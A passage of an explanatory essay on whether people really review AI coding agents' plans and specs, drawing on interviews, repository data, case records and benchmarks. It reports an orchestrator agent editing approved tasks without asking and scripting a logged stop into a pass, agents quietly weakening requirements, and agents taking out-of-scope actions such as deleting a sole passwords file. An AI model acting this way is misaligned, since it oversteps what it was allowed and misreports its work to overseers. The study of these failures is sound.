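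Google's Gemini Deep Research is an older example of a tool whose users rarely edited the plan. It drafts a research plan, waits for the user to start it, then browses the web and writes a report. In *The Inventors of Deep Research*, a Latent Space podcast episode from February 2025, the tool's developers recall that nobody edited the plan in early testing. They added an edit button to make the option more noticeable, but most people still pressed start. Two months later, a user complained in *First impressions of the new Gemini Deep Research (with 2.5 Pro)* (2025) that the option to change the plan was hidden behind a button while the whole interface pushed people to start, so in practice they almost never changed anything.

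Neither source gives a number, but the contrast with a 39% rejection rate is large. Part of the difference may come from the interface, since Claude Code puts "No, keep planning" in the same list as the two ways to approve. The stakes also differ, because a disappointing report wastes five or ten minutes of waiting, so even a short review would rarely be worthwhile under the condition given earlier. Still, once the user pressed start, the plan governed the work. On Latent Space, the developers called the accepted plan a "contract," which the model used to work out which steps to explore in parallel.

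## What developers say and what their repositories show

Usage data show how people responded to a plan, but not whether they read it. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied spec-driven development, in which an agent works from a written spec and not only a chat request. They interviewed 21 practitioners about their habits between May and September 2026, analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and examined published specs in 266 public code repositories.

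Eight of the 21 interviewees had built and released a spec tool. The other 13 used other people's tools or general coding agents. Nearly all of them had an agent draft the spec from what they said they wanted, and then judged the draft themselves. All 21 had volunteered to talk about specs, so they probably care more about specs than most developers do.

### Who reads the draft

Even so, most of the tool users didn't read the whole spec.

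| How they reviewed specs | Tool users | Tool makers |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 3 | 4 |
| In part, or by skimming | 6 | 1 |
| Mainly through agents | 4 | 1 |
| Not classified | 0 | 2 |

People who left the review to agents had other models criticize the draft or asked a model to look for gaps. Agarwal and colleagues object that handing over the review removes the one point where a person decides what the system should do.

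The interviewees who depend most on the spec don't seem to read it more closely, though the groups are far too small for a firm comparison. Of the ten who approve a spec and then let agents build from it with little supervision, three read it in full. Three of the seven who approve each phase separately also read in full, and people in that group sometimes approved a phase after only skimming it.

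Full readers typically worked in organisations where spec review was a team activity involving product managers, senior engineers and technical leads. This pattern is clearest among the tool users, where one of the three full readers shares the review with several colleagues, another needs a technical lead's approval, and the third works in a team that already had a formal process for requirements. The pattern is less clear for the whole group, because the paper describes a team review for only three of the seven full readers. One person whose specs go to a more senior engineer still left their own review mainly to agents.

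Perhaps people read more carefully when a colleague may ask them about a line. But organisations with team reviews may build riskier software or hire more cautious people, and 21 interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

A person can read only part of a spec without rubber-stamping it. One tool maker pointed out that the problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance criteria state what the person wants, while the rest is mostly for the agent. In the accounts example, an administrator who read only the criterion "an account with no login for 90 days no longer exists" would have seen the deletion.

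That works only if the important lines are easy to find. The researchers had a language model judge 1,000 specs from the repositories, and estimated from its answers that 77.6% of specs describe how to build the software as well as what it should do. In 58.2%, the implementation detail fills a section or more. A reader looking for the verb "delete" may have to read through class names, file paths and library versions to find it.

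Most interviewees relied on tests to verify the code, but agents wrote most of those tests, so the tests could repeat a misreading in the spec. Eleven interviewees guarded against this by setting acceptance criteria, defining tests or checking the agent's tests themselves. Only two of the eleven said verification was hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Nobody counted defects, so the eleven may have felt more confident without having better code.

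### Traces in the repositories

The repositories come from SpecMine, a corpus the same researchers built from 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Many of those repositories hold homework, copied templates or one-off experiments, so the sample of 266 includes only projects that use a known spec tool, have at least ten stars from other users, and have changed their specs in at least ten separate commits (saved sets of changes).

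Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author. In 63% of the repositories, only one person has ever changed a spec. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to particular lines of specs. People wrote the other 545, mostly as replies. Only 112 of their comments started a discussion, and these were in 31 repositories. Of the 266 repositories, 210 had no comments on specs.

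Reading leaves no trace in a repository, so these figures don't prove that nobody reads specs. An administrator who studies the accounts plan line by line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves it without reading it.

Many corrections leave no trace either. If the administrator changes "delete" to "disable" before first committing the plan to the repository, the history shows one author and one commit. Later edits can disappear too. OpenSpec moves each completed change to an archive folder, and the histories the researchers retrieved don't follow a file when it moves. Some teams squash several edits into one commit.

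Comments are an incomplete record of discussion. GitHub attaches them to pull requests, but some projects commit specs without opening one. Colleagues can also discuss a spec in a meeting or a chat. The sample contains only public projects, while the interviewees who described team reviews worked in organisations whose specs are often private.

A single author isn't always a bad sign either. If that author also made the request, a second reader would do little to help find misreadings of it.

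Spec Kit's template marks some headings "(mandatory)" as a note to whoever fills it in, and half of the Spec Kit specs in the sample still contain that note. This is only weak evidence that people didn't edit those specs closely, because a careful reader might leave a harmless label alone.

### The cost of writing and reading plans

Most interviewees mentioned the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), time or mental effort required. One said that 80% of their tokens went into making the plan. A team on Reddit compared working from specs with direct prompting and reported that working from specs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team couldn't show that the specs had improved its code.

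In the earlier condition for a worthwhile review, R covered only the review itself. A team deciding whether to have plans at all must also count the time and tokens spent drafting them. One interviewee called writing the code "the easiest part right now," and easier coding lowers L, the effort of fixing a misreading late. Others said that specs saved them rework, so specs may still be worthwhile on large tasks. Most people used specs mainly for new features and skipped them for small fixes and urgent repairs.

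Tool users complained that long specs drafted by agents were hard to read. The median Spec Kit spec in the sample has 1,286 words, which would take about 7 to 13 minutes to read at the rates Monperrus suggests. OpenSpec's specs for a single open change have a median of 334 words, or two to three minutes of reading, although each change also comes with a proposal and a task list. Some tool makers said specs reduced their mental effort because they could read a concise spec instead of the code. Whether plan review saves effort may depend largely on the plan's length.

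The amount of text to review also grows with the project. The median repository in the sample holds 19 specs, with a median length of 673 words, excluding OpenSpec's records of individual changes. One interviewee said that a small change might affect ten other features. The administrator who approves a new rule for inactive accounts might therefore need to reread the specs for payroll access and parental leave, which would take longer than two minutes. Interviewees said that the specs, the code and the comparison between them grow beyond what people can review. One interviewee reads specs in full but refuses to read a thousand lines of code changed in a single operation.

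### Giving up on review

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. About a fifth (20.6%) approve permission requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of what the agent wrote, and shipping it once a test worked.

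The questions covered action approval and the agent's running account of its work, not plans. A plan arrives once per task rather than interrupting every few seconds, so people may have more patience for it. But they have the same reasons to stop reading when the plan is long and they are on a deadline.

Salerno and colleagues also warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as evidence of a preference, since it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. The same caution would apply to an agent that learned from approved plans. If the administrator approved three plans that included a deletion step, the agent might conclude that the company prefers to delete accounts.

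In November, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approve an agent's code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

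Half is a large share for something people may be reluctant to admit. However, "sometimes" could mean once a week or once a year. The reason Wu and colleagues included in the statement also applies less to plans, because the administrator can change a word in a plan in seconds without rewriting anything. If people approve plans they don't understand, it is probably because understanding them takes too long.

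### Developers who dropped the plan

Some developers have concluded that a separate plan isn't worth having. In *Plan mode is dead* (September 2026), Nadeem explained why she had changed her mind about Nuanced, a coding app she had built around planning. The app turned a chat into a written spec through clarifying questions, and the user reviewed, revised and approved the spec before the app built anything.

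Nadeem argues that plan modes served both to give the agent precise instructions and to help people understand what they were building. She thinks better models are quickly making the first purpose obsolete, because people don't need to see decisions a model can reliably make by itself. She considers the second purpose more important than ever, but thinks a plan is the wrong tool for it.

One of her reasons is that planning is different from a plan. She still thinks it is valuable to think a task through, but Nuanced's early users had little interest in the document itself. The specs were long and written by AI, and she struggled to stay focused when she read them. Her company added a guided tour of each spec's important parts, but this put even more text on the screen and made her wonder why the full document existed if people needed a shorter one to use it.

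Her other main reason is that people usually understand part of a problem, try something, and change their minds when they see the result. Nuanced made them "finish thinking" before they could start building. According to 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet that translated the essay, she adds that returning to the planning conversation felt like moving backwards. She thinks the old sequence of planning, approving and executing suited a time when a wrong direction wasted much more work. She now prefers a loop in which the agent acts, checks the result, clarifies what it needs to and acts again.

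In the terms used earlier, Nadeem is saying that L has fallen and that c, the chance that a review catches a misreading, was never high with documents like these. This is a good argument against long plans for work that an agent can quickly redo. It is weaker for the accounts job, because the first attempt may permanently delete something and no model, however capable, can work out from the user directory that "remove" meant "disable".

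Nadeem built Nuanced partly because misunderstandings about intended behaviour were spreading through several files, far below the level of the chat, where she could easily miss them. She now calls it an open question how people can continue to understand a system while hundreds of agents change it at once. Her evidence is mainly the failure of one product, and a shorter or better-written spec might have worked better.

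Jeff (2026) also writes, in *N things I believe about coding with LLMs*, that he used to believe in plan mode but now just types what he wants to achieve, because the models understand. He says the model still plans, but without asking permission. 机器之心 reports a reply to Nadeem from someone who said they worked on Claude Code and used plan mode less now that models better understand the purpose of a task. For complicated changes to core systems, they sometimes ask Claude for an explanatory document, a diagram or an interactive demo, and attach it to the finished change. So they still want to understand the work, but sometimes do so after the agent has written the code.

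In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) describes giving the same coding exercise to 10 to 15 job candidates, who could use any AI tools they liked. The candidates who spent more time planning then had longer and more complex implementation phases. Kellogg doesn't know why. Planning with an agent may have added unnecessary features, or the candidates who found the task hard may have both planned longer and built more slowly.

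Takeuchi, a Japanese developer at the software company FIXER, was using plan mode with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was new at the time. In *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる* (竹内, 2026), an article about trying to do without plan mode, Takeuchi admits to approving plans without much thought because they were long and looked plausible. Even when a plan had gone off course, the model was capable enough to implement it faithfully and without stopping. It duplicated functions that already existed elsewhere, and the code for the app's screens ended up passing data in two incompatible styles. The next plan built on that code and looked just as plausible, so Takeuchi never had a reason to stop.

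Takeuchi blames the lack of any standard to judge a plan against more than plan mode itself. For the next app, which tracks a person's subscriptions, Takeuchi had the agent ask one question at a time and recorded the decisions in eight short files that later work had to follow. This took about 20 questions and 40 minutes. Takeuchi could then explain the reasons for the design, but expects trouble in a team, where each member might answer the questions differently.

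### Developers who kept it

Developers who keep the review step defend it just as firmly. After about nine months with the tool, Tane (2026) writes in *How I Use Claude Code* that his one core principle is never to let the agent write code before he has reviewed and approved a written plan. He finds that this prevents wasted effort and keeps him in control. A guide on the developer site AI Hero recommends plan mode for almost everything, including small bug fixes, because it tests the developer's assumptions before any code exists. Its author may spend an hour planning a large feature. The guide also advises against clearing the conversation between planning and building, so that the agent keeps what it learned from the discussion as well as the approved plan.

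The best argument for keeping plans is that they help people understand the code as well as catch errors. Another developer replying to Nadeem, again according to 机器之心, said that a plan lets people see the agent's strategy and check the design before the work begins, which matters most in large codebases. The developer expects that without this step, people will gradually lose their understanding of the code and code review will become a formality. The developer also worries that weaker developers will produce more without understanding the system, and leave their team with code that is hard to maintain.

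The earlier condition counts only misreadings, so it leaves out this benefit. Reading a sound plan for the accounts job would still teach the administrator how the company's user directory works, which could help them catch an error in a later plan. Anthropic makes the related point that if the approach stays in one engineer's head, colleagues can't comment on it until the finished code arrives.

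All of this depends on people reading the plan. Tane and the guide's author chose the routine and presumably do read, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen at a company that requires plans from everyone. Takeuchi also approved a plan every time, and the codebase still sprawled. Both camps want people to understand what the agent is building, but they disagree about whether a document the agent wrote is a good way to achieve that. It may well be when the plan is short and the reader is motivated, but the interviews suggest that many plans are longer and many readers less motivated.

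### Clarifying an intent or adopting the agent's

A draft can also help people find out what they want. Of the 21 people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, four said working on a spec made their thinking clearer, and another five said the agent's draft exposed gaps in their own intent. Reading it showed them how the agent had understood them and what they hadn't yet decided. One tool maker asks of each draft, "is that what I want?" Only one of these five reads specs in full, so people can learn from a draft without studying every line. One of the others leaves the review mainly to agents but still makes the agent write a spec, because reading it starts a useful conversation about the goal.

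These reports are encouraging but hard to interpret. Suppose the administrator reads "delete every account with no login in the last 90 days" and thinks, "Yes, that's what I want." They may have vaguely wanted to get rid of unused accounts, in which case the draft clarified their intent. Or they may have wanted only to lock out people who had left the company, in which case they adopted the agent's intent in place of their own. Either way, the administrator feels clearer than before, approves the plan, and would probably give an interviewer the same answer.

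Adopting the agent's choice is often harmless. The developer who wanted photo sharing may have no opinion on where the app stores the photos, and people delegate largely to avoid making such choices. Adopting the agent's choice is harmful when it replaces something the person wanted, or would have wanted after a moment's thought.

One way to tell clarifying from anchoring is to look at where a change to the plan came from. In the most useful exchange Leth describes, the agent proposed storing a user's list of categories in his app's settings, the obvious place. Because he had built syncing apps before, Leth asked what would happen with two devices. Settings don't sync, so the categories wouldn't have either, and the agent had to move them into the main data model and add several features nobody had mentioned. The draft prompted Leth to state a requirement that came from his own experience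 and appeared nowhere in the plan, which is good evidence of clarifying. Changing 90 days to 120 is weaker evidence, since that may only be anchoring.

Another test is to imagine the opposite draft. If the administrator would have approved "disable" just as readily, the approval is weak evidence of which one they wanted. They may not mind either way, or they may not have thought about it. A reviewer can ask this about any important line in a few seconds. Answering honestly is harder, because people who have just read a sensible reason for deletion may find it difficult to imagine having wanted anything else.

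Takeuchi relies on being able to explain each decision in one's own words. This is a reasonable check, but the agent gave a recommendation and reasons with each question, so a person could repeat those reasons and mistake them for their own. In one question, the agent recommended a framework for the app, listed four advantages and three alternatives, and then said the framework was more than a personal app needed. This at least gave Takeuchi something to disagree with, whereas a plan that only named the framework would not have shown that there was a choice.

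A better example from the same project began with Takeuchi's own knowledge of how people use subscriptions. The design allowed a subscription to be either active or cancelled. While building the app, Takeuchi noticed that people also pause things, such as a gym membership for two months. The agent's questions then helped to settle what "paused" meant for the monthly total, the reminders and the screens. Takeuchi noticed the need only after approval, which fits what the interviewees said about their intent developing as they built. A person who changes their mind at that stage wasn't necessarily misled by the plan.

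The simplest precaution is for the administrator to write down what they want before opening the draft. If they write "people who have left shouldn't be able to log in," they can compare the plan with something the agent didn't write. They may still decide that deletion is better, but they will know that they changed their mind.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of specs comes from people working out their goals before they delegate, rather than from the agent having the document. They propose an experiment in which some people write a spec and give it to the agent, others write one that the agent never sees, and a third group writes none. If the second group did nearly as well as the first, that would suggest the benefit comes mostly from writing the spec. In most current tools, though, the agent writes the spec and the person reads or skims it. If the benefit comes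 from working out the goal, a developer who approves the agent's draft without reading it would miss that benefit.

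## Case records of what happens after approval

After a person approves a plan, the agent can still go wrong in two ways. It can faithfully carry out a plan based on a misreading of the request and build the wrong thing, as the lock-in argument predicts, or it can depart from a correct plan while doing the work, which is implementation drift.

### Nine features with approval at every stage

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) analysed the logs of nine features in seven projects, which they had run themselves with Claude Code in September and October 2026. Four features were software, and the other five were parts of books, a research dossier and the paper itself.

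In one workflow, the agent first interviews the user and writes a decision record, then a spec, a plan and a task list. The user approves each document before work on the next one starts. A separate reviewing agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects. During execution, an orchestrator agent gives each task to a new agent, which receives only that task and a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project's files with an earlier inventory. If it finds a change that wasn't declared in any task, it is supposed to stop.

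In the four projects with surviving review reports, the reviewing agent found at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 first drafts, including every spec and every task list. The most common defects were technical claims without a source, subjective acceptance criteria, and checks that nobody could run as written. The reviewing agent can find these because it has the draft, its template, the preceding document and notes from earlier work.

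Those materials also limit what the reviewing agent can find. If the decision record for the accounts job read "remove inactive accounts" and the spec read "delete," the agent could object that the spec contained a decision that wasn't in the record, which is one of the listed defects. It couldn't tell whether the administrator wanted deletion. If the record also read "delete," the agent would have nothing to object to. It can check whether one document follows from another, but users express what they want only in the interview and the approvals.

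The 15 drafts may also include some false alarms. The reviewing agent reported problems in all but 5 of its 111 reports, although its instructions described finding none as the usual result, and nobody checked which findings were real defects.

In one incident, the documents at least partly revealed a misreading. During work on a technical book, the orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. Abdo and Brom replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but within two minutes the orchestrator had edited the tasks and started them without asking. Abdo and Brom later noticed the new figures and ordered the orchestrator to restore the old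 ones.

The file check then flagged the restoration as an undeclared change because no approved task mentioned it. This is a small example of lock-in, where the workflow's rules treated the users' correction of a mistake as an irregularity. The flag did them little harm, since they had the authority to insist on the correction.

The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a cloud-sync program that altered files in the project folder, and three from changes the orchestrator itself had made outside any task, mostly at Abdo and Brom's request. One came from a verification command. Only one came from an agent carrying out a task, when the agent ran a syntax check that nobody had asked for.

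Only four of the 11 flagged checks stopped the work, though the rule required all of them to. After the figures were restored, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued. The count of 11 is too low, because Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean.

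The agents carrying out tasks mostly kept to their declared files, but it isn't clear that the declarations were the reason. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and had no comparison group. Claude Code also did much of the analysis, using logs it had written.

### One refactoring against a frozen spec

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports a single, much larger change to a 717,725-line application that Abenhaïm had written and maintained alone. Closing a panel in the application used to end the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to keep running while the panel was closed, with nothing lost when it was reopened.

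The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a spec, which Abenhaïm skimmed. The agent then compared the spec with the existing code in 14 refinement cycles and made about 85 corrections to the spec. It found nothing to correct in the last cycle, so Abenhaïm froze the spec at 55 pages and the agent wrote the code. The agent then compared the code with the frozen spec in 17 verification cycles and made 116 corrections to the code before anyone ran the program. Nobody read the code. The program behaved as specified on its first run, and Abenhaïm observed no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The work took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

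The two sets of cycles found different errors. Comparing the spec with the existing code revealed dependencies the agent had overlooked, and the number of files in the spec grew from 110 to 160. Comparing the new code with the spec led to 116 corrections, which suggests that an agent can depart from a detailed spec in many places even when its only job is to implement it, and that repeated comparison can remove much of this drift.

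Neither comparison could show whether the spec described what Abenhaïm wanted. The match depended on the original request, one exchange about scope and the skim. These may have been enough here, because the request was long, explained the bug that had prompted it, and described the new stop button down to its size. A request like "remove inactive accounts" gives an agent much less information. After release, Abenhaïm revised one interface decision, which meant changing a single source file and its tests.

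Abenhaïm ended the verification after two cycles in a row found nothing to correct. This is limited evidence that no errors remained, because the number of corrections hadn't fallen steadily. There were 2 in the fifth cycle, 13 in the eighth and 10 in the fifteenth, just before the two clean cycles. Abenhaïm's company sells the agent, and the case covers only one task, with no comparison.

### Following the wrong document

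Experiments give a better idea of what agents do when a document conflicts with other evidence. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of every session. In each project, the file specified one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify Python's print command for progress messages when the code used Python's logging system.

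Across 320 runs, Claude Code and Codex CLI added a feature to each project. In half of the runs, the user's instruction file included a sentence telling the agent to follow the code when it conflicted with the documentation. In the 160 runs without that sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code.

Without the extra sentence, Claude Code named the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex CLI named the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. With the extra sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, and neither agent rewrote any working code.

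Xu and Wu attribute this to the file reaching the model as an instruction and the code reaching it as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hostile text in a file or web page can't take control of the agent. Xu and Wu didn't test approved plans, but a plan the user has just told the agent to carry out probably ranks as an instruction too.

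Claude Code's behaviour is easy to defend. The request didn't mention conventions, and a team might well write a new convention into the file before updating the old code. In that case the agent should follow the file and mention the conflict. Claude Code mentioned it in its final reply, after doing the work, which is early enough when the conflict is about progress messages. But if an agent deletes the accounts and then points out that the company's other scripts only disable them, the administrator has to restore the accounts.

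### Drifting from the right document

Agents that follow one line of a document so literally can still ignore others. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of model and agent software on 358 programming tasks. The tasks stated constraints on how to do the work, such as changing files in only one folder, reproducing a bug before fixing it, or listing the commands run. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, met 70.1% of the individual constraints and passed every item on 19.0% of the tasks.

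The 19.0% is a strict measure, since one command missing from a report fails the whole task. Each task had nearly ten items on average. If an agent passed each of ten items 69% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only about 2% of the time. The actual 19.0% is much higher, so the failures must cluster in certain tasks. Even so, an agent is less likely to follow every line of a long plan than of a short one.

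Agents did fairly well at staying within limits on what they could change but had difficulty doing things in the required order. They did worst at reporting, where they met 41.0% of constraints on average. A person who uses the agent's closing summary to check whether it kept to the plan is therefore relying on one of the things agents do least well.

A model that classified the failures attributed 38.2% of them to constraints the agent hadn't noticed. It inferred this from the constraints and the judges' reasoning, so the figure is only a rough guide to causes. Engineers who checked a sample of the constraints judged 94% of them feasible, so a few may have been impossible to meet. The constraints came from the benchmark, and agents might follow plans they had drafted themselves more closely. Newer models may also do better.

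Some drift is deliberate, at least in the sense that the agent considers the right choice and rejects it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe an agent adding a feature to a Python library. The feature had to repair the parts of a record that had failed to convert and preserve the parts that had converted correctly. The agent first considered applying new data only to the failed parts, which would have met the requirement. It then chose to merge everything, which could overwrite good data, and in its reasoning called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

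Wang and Zhang sort the reasons for such choices into four types: the agent may reinterpret the requirement, assume that some cases will never arise, settle for a weaker version, or decide that the requirement conflicts with another. When they asked agents to report these choices before writing code, GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 105. The counts include cases where the agent was still undecided.

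In the accounts example, the approved plan might correctly tell the agent to skip people on leave. The agent could then assume that no leave lasts longer than 90 days and write no code to skip them. The accounts of people on longer leave would still be at risk, even though the administrator had read and approved the correct instruction.

An agent can also do more than the document allows. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the statement of what the agent was authorised to do from 76 requests and changed nothing else. The share of runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, agents asked to tidy a folder also deleted a file that held the only copy of a system's passwords.

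This is some reason to put a line in every plan about what the agent must leave alone. However, in a broader set of 500 scenarios that also varied other features of the task, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The software around the model made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The tests ran with permission checks off, so Claude Code's auto mode might have blocked some of these actions. A scope statement also has to be correct. If the agent drafts one that authorises it to delete accounts, the statement repeats the agent's misreading.

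### From spec to code to tests

The tests an agent writes can repeat the mistakes in its code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that language models had written for short exercises and had the models write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught the fault about 14% of the time, compared with about 25% for tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone.

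The models did barely better when shown both the description and the code than when shown the code alone. Once a model could see the code, it apparently relied on it to decide what correct behaviour was. All five models showed this pattern. Most were small, and the researchers had deliberately kept faults that were hard to find, so the rates themselves may not apply to current agents on real projects.

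Having an agent write the tests from the spec, without seeing the code, reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents built checks from written specs for 291 tasks. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected correct code on 15% to 27%.

Writing tests from the spec doesn't help when the spec is wrong. The accounts job shows how one misunderstanding can pass every stage.

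| Document or code | Content | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Remove inactive accounts" | Nothing | |
| Spec | Delete accounts after 90 days without a login | The existing system | Passes, because the system can delete accounts |
| Code | A daily job that deletes those accounts | The spec | Passes |
| Tests | An account idle for 91 days no longer exists | The spec | Pass |
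| Final report | The job meets the spec and all tests pass | The test results | Accurate |

All this agreement comes from a single reading of the word "remove." Three checks that each catch half of all errors would together miss one error in eight if they were independent. But a misreading in the spec gets past all three every time, because each relies on the spec being correct.

A human programmer might have stopped this by asking whether the company really wanted to delete accounts. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that older research on requirements mostly assumed a developer would interpret a spec before coding it. When a model turns the spec directly into code, whatever the spec leaves out can become plausible but wrong behaviour.

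Errors in code can also end up in the spec. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that models writing formal specifications for faulty programs sometimes adapted the specification to the fault, so that the verification software accepted the program. This was fairly rare, but it is a risk for teams that have an agent document existing code and then treat the resulting specification as the standard.

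### Spec decay

A spec that was right when a person approved it can be wrong a few months later because the code has changed and the spec hasn't. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes how this spec decay usually happens. A developer changes the code and puts off updating the spec. The tests still pass, so nobody notices the gap, and a later agent works from the old text.

Instruction files go out of date in the same way, and there is some evidence of how common this is. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the files that configure AI tools had never changed after their first commit, though some of those files may still be accurate. Another study they cite used a checking tool and found that instruction files in 23.0% of 356 public repositories referred to code that no longer existed. This also happens in active projects. For 13 days after the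 software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file for agents still gave the version as 18 and advised them to skip the newer patterns.

Specs full of implementation detail probably go out of date faster, since more of their lines depend on how the code works. Agarwal and colleagues found that the practitioners they interviewed compared specs with code mainly when they finished a change, and less often afterwards.

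An outdated spec can also lead an agent to undo a correction. Suppose the administrator discovers the deletions and tells the agent, "I meant disable." The agent fixes the code and the tests, but nobody edits the approved spec. Months later, another agent opens the spec to add a feature, reads that the job should delete accounts, and changes the code back. Codex CLI made much the same kind of change to working code in a quarter of its runs without the extra sentence.

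The spec-derived tests that Piskala recommends would have exposed the mismatch if the old test had stayed in place. But the agent that fixed the code also updated the test, so the tests passed and only the spec still required deletion.

A rule that gives the code precedence, like Xu and Wu's, would protect the administrator's correction. But if the spec correctly called for disabling accounts and the code had drifted into deleting them, an agent following the rule would keep deleting them. No fixed order of precedence works for both cases, because whether the spec or the code is wrong depends on what the administrator wanted. The agent can at least report the conflict, as both agents did in all 160 runs with the extra sentence. That sentence asked for the report in the final reply, though, and the administrator would need it before the agent starts work.

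## Trials of other ways to review

Researchers have tested several alternatives to reading and approving an agent's plan, from making people think before they see the agent's answer to having a second agent look for errors. Most of these trials used requests that the researchers had written, and measured how well people found planted errors or blocked unwanted actions. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well these methods catch an agent's misreading of what a user wants.

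### Making the person think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Doctors use similar methods, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for about a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

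In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. Each forcing version made people either wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first, which they could then change.

| Share of meals where people picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
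| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did better still. It made no significant difference over all the meals. If people did 19 points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but only one point better overall, they probably did a little worse when it was right. A similar step in plan review might lead reviewers to send back more good plans.

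Participants also found the forcing versions more complex. The more they liked or trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a company that picks its review screen based on user preference could end up with a bad one.

The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. For misread intent, answering first still has the advantage of giving the administrator their own answer to compare with the plan. But if they write only "get rid of inactive accounts", they repeat the ambiguity that misled the agent.

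Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing prompts with the AI plans for writing tasks described earlier. One group got a prompt to choose a step and state the assumptions behind it. Another got a prompt to identify the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group got both prompts, and a control group only clicked "Proceed."

People who named assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, but they did not differ significantly from the control group. The comparison with the control group matters more to a toolmaker deciding whether to add a prompt. In the paper's adjusted model, the order is reversed, with accuracy at 33% for people who named assumptions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. Ghosh and colleagues describe these figures as consistent with the raw ones and don't explain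 the reversal. Without an explanation, the experiment is poor evidence that either prompt improves accuracy.

The prompts did make people read more of the plan. In separate sessions with 12 people, five went straight to the finished draft and three used the plan only for reference, but the prompts led people back to steps they hadn't examined. One participant noticed that the plan relied on information the task hadn't supplied. Another saw that it favoured one group's point of view, a choice the task description didn't mention. Scenario-based inspection similarly gives each reader something specific to look for.

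### Judging examples

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a system that asks the user about single cases before it shows any code. Asking about cases is useful because a person who would accept a rule may object to one of its results. A language model writes several candidate programs and possible tests from a short request. TiCoder runs every test on every program, then shows the user the most informative test and asks whether it describes what they want. The user can answer yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder uses the answer to discard or demote candidates.

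A test is most informative when it splits the candidates evenly. If n⁺ programs pass a test and n⁻ fail it, the test's score is

min(n⁺, n⁻) / max(n⁺, n⁻).

With ten programs, an even split scores 1 and a nine-to-one split scores about 0.11. When the split is even, either answer from the user eliminates half the programs.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. If both lists contain the number 3 twice, some programs will return it once and others twice. The user can settle which they meant with a single answer.

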